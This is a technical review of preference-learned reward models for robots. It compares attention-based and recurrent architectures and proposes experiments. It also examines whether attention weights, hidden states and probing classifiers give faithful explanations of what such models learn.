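Judges can also disagree because they want different things. Yuan and colleagues tested this by drawing the same number of pairs from 10, 25, 50 or 100 workers. With ten workers, PrefMoE, which blends several experts, scored about the same as PrefMMT. As the pool grew, PrefMoE's score barely changed, while PrefMMT's fell more than any other model's in the test. On locomotion, adding a second expert raised the score by 4.2 points, and adding two more raised it by another 2.7. The extra parameters evidently did no harm with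 2,000 labels. A router could just as well blend recurrent experts, but Yuan and colleagues did not test an LSTM.

### Models that start with pretraining

PT and the LSTM baseline start from random weights, so a few hundred labels have to teach them everything about the task. *Robometer* instead starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model already trained on images and text, and then learns from more than a million trajectories of 21 types of robot. It needs no human preference labels for this. Its training pairs come from the data in three ways:

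- A successful attempt beats a failed or less complete attempt at the same task.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of another task.
- A video playing forwards beats a version in which part of the action runs backwards.

For a new task, the model needs only a written instruction. In one test with a real robot arm, its rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice, without any labels for that task. On videos from unfamiliar scenes, its rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the true order of failed, partial and successful attempts. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.64 would mean the model ordered about 82% of pairs correctly.

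Pretraining explains much of this, because a transformer with 500 million parameters and no pretrained backbone had a rank correlation of only 0.01. But pretraining on images and text alone was not enough. On a separate dataset of robot failures, *Robometer* reached 0.44 without new training and 0.80 after fine-tuning on 11,000 trajectories, while Qwen3-VL-4B reached 0.10 after the same fine-tuning. Adapting such a model to a new domain can therefore take far more data than the hundreds of pairs that PT used, even if nobody has to compare the trajectories by hand.

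Training a pretrained model on comparisons as well as progress scores also seems to work better than using progress scores alone. *RoboReward* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained to rate progress from 1 to 5. On the paper's own benchmark, the model's average error was 0.665 points, slightly lower than GPT-5 mini's 0.691. The *Robometer* model, when trained on the same data, had a rank correlation of 0.55 on unfamiliar scenes, compared with 0.47 for the *RoboReward* model. The two also differed in how failed examples were created, so the comparisons may not explain the whole difference. In a more controlled test on simulated tasks, adding comparisons to progress labels raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.92.

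*Large Reward Models* (2026) gets comparisons from single videos. One of its models takes an earlier and a later frame in random order and learns to prefer the later one. Training updates only small matrices added to a frozen pretrained backbone. The model takes just two or three frames at a time, so it has much less access to history than PT.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) spreads the labelling budget over many training tasks. Its transformer learns to use comparisons given in its input, so it can adapt to a new task from very few comparisons without changing its weights. The model outputs actions instead of rewards, and the new task has to resemble the training tasks.

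None of these projects compares attention with recurrence. Transformers have a practical advantage because the large pretrained models that researchers build on are transformers. But an instruction to put a marker in a holder does not specify how carefully the robot should move, so learning a particular person's standards would presumably still take some comparisons from that person.

### A learning-curve experiment

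A proper test would train five models: a well-tuned Markovian network, the LSTM baseline, an LSTM with learned weights, PT, and PT with all its weights equal. Each would learn from 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 labels, with the smaller sets contained in the larger ones. The stored behaviour used for policy training would stay the same, unlike in Hejna and Sadigh's experiment.

The experiment would also need several independent sets of labels, whereas Kim and colleagues used one set for all eight runs. With D label sets and K training runs per set, the standard error of the average score is

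$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_L^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{DK}}$$

where σ_L is the spread between label sets and σ_T is the spread between training runs. If both are 10 points, eight runs on one set give a standard error of 10.6, while one run on each of eight sets gives 5.0.

Every model should get the same number of tuning attempts at each label budget, and validation pairs should count towards that budget. All models should use crops, but the history-dependent ones should still process the full segment. A separate set of 1,000 pairs would measure how well each reward model predicts the judge's preferences. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points.

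The main result would be the ratio of n_LSTM(q) to n_PT(q) at several target scores q, with an uncertainty range. If the LSTM never reached a target, the experiment would give only a lower bound on the ratio. The tasks should include the large mazes and a version of the Key task with scripted labels, where the correct reward is known to depend on history. If PT needed fewer labels in the mazes but not in the Key task, its advantage would probably come from something other than its use of history.

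Labelling eight separate sets of 1,600 pairs plus the test pairs for one dataset would take 13,800 judgements, or about 19 hours at five seconds each. At the speed Kim and colleagues report for PT, the 240 training runs would take about 280 hours on one graphics card, not counting the tuning.

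## Whether attention weights and hidden states can be read

Policy scores show how well a reward model works, but not why it scores one segment above another. A researcher who knew why might notice, for example, that the model rewards a robot for lying still near the goal, and could add labels to correct this before training a policy. Researchers can plot PT's importance weights along a segment, and the LSTM baseline's hidden state if it is small enough.

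*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls such a display plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A display can have one property without the other, and a plausible but unfaithful one may do the most harm because it makes people confident in a wrong account.

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something and observing the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if removing the parts it marks as important harms performance in proportion. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that the model must have been trained on inputs altered in this way. Otherwise, the output may change only because the input is unfamiliar to the model.

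### What the attention curves show

The importance weights in PT's two published AntMaze curves peak at the turn towards the goal and at the flip. Both plotted segments come from the large maze with play data, and Kim and colleagues give no rule for choosing them. They also made videos with a coloured border that brightens as the weight rises, and judged by eye that the weights matched human intent. They did not count how often peaks coincide with important events in a larger sample.

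Zhao and colleagues plotted attention inside PrefMMT for four segments, a success and a failure from each of two tasks.

| Segment | Attention plotted | Steps with high or rising weight | What the robot was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, success | Among states | 23 and 93 | Turning towards the goal, then nearing the last corner |
| Maze, failure | Among actions | 53 to 84 | Flipping over, then struggling on the ground |
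| Window, success | Between states and actions | 28, and from 83 on | Starting to reach for the handle, then closing the window |
| Window, failure | Between states and actions | 0 to 32, and higher afterwards | Trying to reach the handle, then swinging aimlessly |

These readings are plausible, but it would be hard for such curves to look wrong. In the failed window segment, attention rises while the arm reaches for the handle and rises further while it swings about, so nearly the whole segment counts as important. Each segment also has three attention curves, any of which could match an important event. If a person would accept 30 of 100 steps as part of such an event, a peak at a random step would match 30% of the time, and at least one of three random peaks would match 66% of the time.

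Neither group changed the weights or the steps to test whether the displays were faithful. PrefMMT's curves are also less directly related to the score than PT's, because PrefMMT has no weight layer.

### Weight, reward and effect on the score

PT's importance weights are always positive, so they show how much a step counts but not whether it counts for or against the segment. The peaks for the turn and the flip look alike. To tell which way a step counts, a reader has to look at the reward curve, whose zero point is arbitrary.

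One way to combine the two curves is to remove a step from the weighted average by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1. The step's effect is the old score minus the new one:

$$S - S_{-t} = \frac{w_t\,(\hat r_t - S)}{1 - w_t}$$

For the three-step segment with rewards of 1, 2 and −1 and a score of 1.4, this gives:

| Step | Reward | Weight | Weight × reward | Effect on the score |
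|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.90 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.27 |

Step 1 has three times the weight of step 3 but a smaller effect, because its reward is closer to the segment's score. A step whose reward equals the score has no effect, however high its weight. Step 1 also lowers the score, even though its weight times its reward is positive. Adding 10 to every reward would change the three steps' products of weight and reward to 3.3, 7.2 and 0.9 but leave their effects the same.

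When a segment wins only because the other one went badly, the decisive moment does not appear on its own weight curve at all.

### Influence through later steps

Even this calculation misses part of a step's influence. PT computes each reward from a vector x_t that already mixes in earlier steps, so changing the state at step k can affect the score in three ways:

$$\frac{dS}{ds_k} = w_k \frac{\partial \hat r_k}{\partial s_k} + \sum_{t>k} w_t \frac{\partial \hat r_t}{\partial s_k} + \sum_{t} \hat r_t \frac{\partial w_t}{\partial s_k}$$

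The three terms are the change in step k's own reward, the changes in later rewards, and the changes in the importance weights throughout the segment. The weight of step k measures only its share in the first term.

Suppose PT has learned the Key task correctly. In one segment, the single step in the key zone has a reward of 0 and a weight of 0.01, while 20 treasure steps have rewards of 1 and a combined weight of 0.8. All other rewards are 0, so the score is 0.8. Setting the key step's weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises the score slightly, to 0.81. Removing the key visit from the input lowers every treasure reward to 0, so the score also falls to 0. A person looking only at the weights would miss that the treasure rewards depend on the key visit.

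The LSTM baseline's reward curve has the same blind spot, because the key step itself earns nothing.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attention rollout, a method meant to track this mixing. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents what each token keeps of itself, and multiplies the results across layers. If every treasure step gives 0.6 of its attention to the key step in PT's causal layer, rollout passes on half of that, so the key step receives at least 0.24 of the total weight instead of 0.01. By contrast, *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* averages attention across layers, which does not trace how information passes from one layer to the next. Rollout leaves out the content of the value vectors and the feed-forward network, and it cannot show whether a step helped or harmed the segment.

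### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing argued about attention weights well before PT. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models that read a text in both directions with an LSTM, average the hidden states using attention weights, and predict a label from the average. PT has a similar structure but averages rewards instead of hidden states.

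Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. They used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With an LSTM encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on movie reviews, so the rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs. Across all datasets, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect the LSTM causes the difference, because each of its hidden states may contain information from every word in the text.

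They then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had most of the attention. In one negative review, attention was concentrated on the word "waste", yet shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found almost completely different ones. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, where a few words indicate the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

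Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second experiment. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights chosen separately for each text do not belong to any model that could have produced them. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

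Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. In one, they replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrained the model. On two news datasets, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies from that change alone. It varied little for short movie-review sentences but a great deal for patients without diabetes.

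In a third test, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while distributing its attention differently. It succeeded, though the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. On movie reviews, the adversary matched the original's F1 score while its attention differed by 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69.

The last test used attention weights to guide a simple network that sees each word on its own. The table gives its F1 scores.

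| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights improved the simple network's predictions on every task, while the adversary's weights usually made them worse. Attention therefore contains information about which words matter. But an equally accurate model can have different attention weights, so the weights are not the only faithful account of a prediction. The two papers disagree more about what should count as an explanation than about the evidence.

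Their findings give reason for caution in reading PT's weights. PT's causal layer mixes information across steps, as the LSTM does across words, and they found weak correlations where such mixing occurred. PT can also fit the same preference labels with different combinations of rewards and weights, and PrefMMT's results suggest that PT may not need its weights to perform well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's guided network would be easy to adapt. Researchers could freeze the attention weights from a trained PT and train a Markovian reward model to predict labels with them. If the model predicted new labels better with PT's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself, PT's weights would contain useful information about which steps matter to the judge.

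### Later evidence on attention

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone should use attention to rank inputs when saliency methods, such as gradients and leaving inputs out, exist for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) concluded from experiments with people that attention does not work as an explanation that increases trust and reliance, even though they studied only tasks where attention correlates well with other importance measures.

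More recent papers treat attention as a useful clue that needs testing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reviews experiments that switched off single attention heads. Heads that gave high weights to neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads for rare words had lower weights but were essential for unusual inputs. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) accepts that attention weights do not directly determine what each input contributes. It uses them to help calculate Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over many combinations of inputs.

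*CVTA* (2026) concludes that the attention weights are faithful in its model, which predicts irregularly measured time series and uses attention to combine information from different variables. Setting the three highest weights to zero and rescaling the rest made predictions substantially and consistently worse. The same test on PT would remove steps from the final average, as in the three-step example above. PT could pass this test without its weights showing that the key visit mattered, because the test does not change the causal layer's mixing.

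### Plots of two-dimensional hidden states

Early and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their LSTM models as points in a plane and coloured each point by the true state of the task. In the model with the skip connection, the points formed recognisable patterns:

- In Key, states with and without the key lie apart. Each group also divides by horizontal position, which reflects the agent's two possible starting areas.
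- In Timer, time runs along a curve, with few points near step 50, when the treasure's reward changes sign.
- In Moving, the states record both the time and the direction in which the treasure is moving.
- In Lunar Lander, a sparse region separates states before and after the 50th step on the landing pad.

The other two LSTM designs produced less clearly separated states.

Early and colleagues also wrote probe trajectories by hand and tracked the hidden state along them. In Timer, one agent entered the treasure zone exactly at step 50, one entered too late, one too early, and one jumped in and out. The hidden state roughly followed the jumps but was less clear near step 50, where the predicted reward took two steps to change instead of one. In Charger, the charge level was recoverable from the hidden state, which also changed as the agent moved in and out of the charging zone. In Key, the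 hidden state jumped when the agent picked up the key and again when it entered the treasure zone. The second jump shows that the state also stores some information about position, although the output network already receives this through the skip connection.

This is stronger evidence than PT's two curves, because Early and colleagues knew the right answer. The colours show whether the hidden state separates situations that differ, and the probe trajectories show how the state and the reward respond to changes in behaviour. However, the state and the reward both respond to the same input, so something other than the hidden state could be changing the reward. A direct test would take the model's memory from a run where the agent has the key and copy it into a run where the agent is in the same position without the key. If the predicted treasure reward rose from 0 to 1, the model would be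 using that memory.

For an LSTM, such a copy has to include both the hidden state and the cell state. If the hidden state has two numbers, the cell state has two more. When the output gate is nearly closed, the hidden state is close to zero whatever the cell state contains, so a plot of the hidden state can miss information stored in the cell state.

The conditions for these plots were also unusually favourable. Early and colleagues knew the hidden quantities in advance, so they limited the hidden state to two numbers, which also made it possible to plot. They showed the run that predicted rewards best, and the labels were exact returns. The plots show that a small LSTM can learn a readable state, but not how often training produces one.

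### Wider hidden states and probing classifiers

With human labels, nobody knows the true hidden states, so researchers can't use them to colour a plot of the model's hidden states. A hidden state with more than two dimensions also has to be projected onto a plane to be plotted, and the projection may lose a small difference that has a large effect on the reward. If the states fall into a few clear groups, researchers may be able to extract a finite-state machine, but states that track a judge's growing annoyance with a wandering robot would probably not form such groups.

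Probing classifiers work at any width. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe as a separate model that learns to predict a chosen property from a network's internal values. To test whether an AntMaze reward model remembers an earlier fall, researchers could label every recorded step by whether the ant had already flipped over, save the hidden state at each step, and fit

$$P(\text{earlier fall} \mid h_t) = \sigma(u^\top h_t + b)$$

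The reward model stays fixed, and only u and b change. A simulator can supply the labels for falls, rotations or time spent wandering, so researchers need no extra human judgements. But they can only test for properties they have thought of.

A probe can also be accurate because it has memorised its training labels. A linear probe can generally fit any labelling of up to 257 steps if each state has 256 numbers, but of only three steps if each state has two. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising, which give a baseline. Neighbouring steps in a trajectory are nearly identical, so the test steps should come from trajectories that the probe has not seen.

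Time is another shortcut, since a fall is more likely to have happened by step 90 than by step 10. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a suitable control for language models, which shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in the sequence. A probe that only reads the position will do just as well on the shuffled labels. For a reward model, researchers should also train a probe on the current state and action alone. If the current state shows an ant lying on its back, the probe can detect the fall without memory.

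Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that the model never uses. A probe can also miss information that affects the model's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on language models in which inserted vectors steered the answer in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, although none of three decoding methods could read the answer from the model's internal values.

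The same probes work on PT's vectors x_t. PT even makes it easier to check whether the model uses what a probe finds. Its reward is a linear function of x_t with weights v, so moving x_t by a small amount α in the probe's direction u changes the reward by

$$\Delta \hat r_t = \alpha\, v^\top u$$

If this product is zero, the direction does not affect the reward at that step, though it may still affect the importance weights through the queries and keys. The LSTM baseline's output network is nonlinear, so a direction's effect on the reward varies from step to step, and researchers would have to measure it over many steps.

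### Tests that suit both architectures

The simplest common test alters one step or a short stretch of a segment and measures how much the score changes. Because PT averages its rewards and the LSTM baseline sums them, researchers should divide each change by the spread of that model's scores across segments. They could then check whether altering steps with high importance weights, or steps that a display highlights for other reasons, changes the score more than altering steps chosen at random.

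What replaces a step affects the test as much as which step is chosen. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer et al., 2025) points out that replacing important values with a constant such as zero can strengthen a prediction instead of weakening it. For a robot, a tilt of zero may mean standing upright, so setting the tilt to zero during a fall could look like a recovery. Deleting steps makes the robot jump between places, which never happens in the training data and fails the condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Restarting the simulator just before the event and choosing different actions is better because the behaviour stays realistic. However, everything afterwards may change too, so the test applies to a stretch of behaviour instead of a single step.

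When only step k changes, the LSTM baseline's total change splits into two parts:

$$\Delta S = \Delta \hat r_k + \sum_{t>k} \Delta \hat r_t$$

The sum on the right measures how much the model relies on memory. For PT, researchers could compare the later rewards directly, without the importance weights. If changes to early steps hardly affected later rewards, the model would be almost Markovian in practice, and its use of history would explain little of its success. This would be worth checking on the locomotion tasks, where a retuned Markovian model did about as well as PT.

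A second test plants an event that decides the labels. For example, a robot arm could briefly twitch its gripper in half of the segments, and a scripted teacher could prefer every segment with a twitch. Researchers would first test each model on new labels to confirm that it has learned the rule. Someone who does not know the rule would then try to find it from the attention weights, the hidden states or the effects of changing steps. Adding an equally visible movement that does not affect the labels would show whether a display just highlights anything unusual. In a harder version, the twitch would matter only if the arm later reached the target, as in the example of the key and the treasure.

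Earlier work suggests that many displays would fail. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) planted signals in synthetic data and tested saliency methods on recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers. The methods generally did not reliably find the important features at the right times. Results improved substantially when the researchers measured the importance of each time step and then of each feature within it. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) also uses planted signals, but to compare scores from altering the input with the known answer. The same comparison would show whether altering steps is a reliable test for reward models.

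Explanations of recurrent networks may also put too much importance on the last time steps. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) found that explanations of an LSTM put nearly all the importance there. The problem may be less severe in the LSTM baseline, because the reward at every step contributes directly to the score.

A third test is to train the same model several times with different random seeds and compare the displays. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) did this for models of students in online courses. Feature importance varied widely with the model's seed but much less with the explanation method's seed. Kim and colleagues trained eight PT models per dataset on identical labels but did not report whether the models' attention weights peaked at the same steps. Two unrelated rankings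 of 100 steps would share an average of 0.25 steps in their top five, so real agreement should be easy to detect.

Attention weights are easy to compare between training runs because every run gives one number per step. Hidden states are harder to compare, since two LSTMs can store the same fact in different coordinates. Researchers can instead compare how well probes work in each run, or which pairs of steps have similar states. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that attention heads in GPT-like language models varied considerably between training runs, especially in the middle layers, while the vectors that carry information from layer to layer were much more stable. If this also holds for a network as small as PT, its vectors x_t may be more useful to study than its attention weights. Agreement between runs does not prove faithfulness, because every run may have learned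 the same shortcut.

### Tests on learned reward models

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran any of these three tests on PT or the LSTM baseline. The closest precedents concern simpler reward models. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied gradients, blurring and hand-made inputs to networks that compute a reward from a state, an action and the next state. In a grid world, the learned reward depended mainly on the next state, which surprised the researchers. The hand-made inputs sometimes revealed more than the saliency maps, which supports Early and colleagues' use of probe trajectories.

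*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) replaces part of a trajectory with an alternative that starts from the same state and compares the rewards. Its reward function is Markovian, so the reward for each part does not depend on what came before. With PT or an LSTM, the rewards after the replaced part might change even if the robot behaved identically from then on, so the comparison would have to include those later steps too.

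*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of reward models that judge text by adding the supposed reason to a response and removing it, and checking in each case whether the reward changes as predicted. For a robot, the equivalent would be to add a fall to a good segment and remove one from a bad segment.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has judges choose between two clips and mark their reasons, then trains a model to predict both the reward and the reason. The predicted reasons describe the choice in the judge's own terms, which attention weights and hidden states do not. But a network can predict the right reason and still compute its reward from something else, so the predicted reasons need the same tests. If the model predicts a fall as the reason for rejecting a clip, removing the fall should raise that clip's score.
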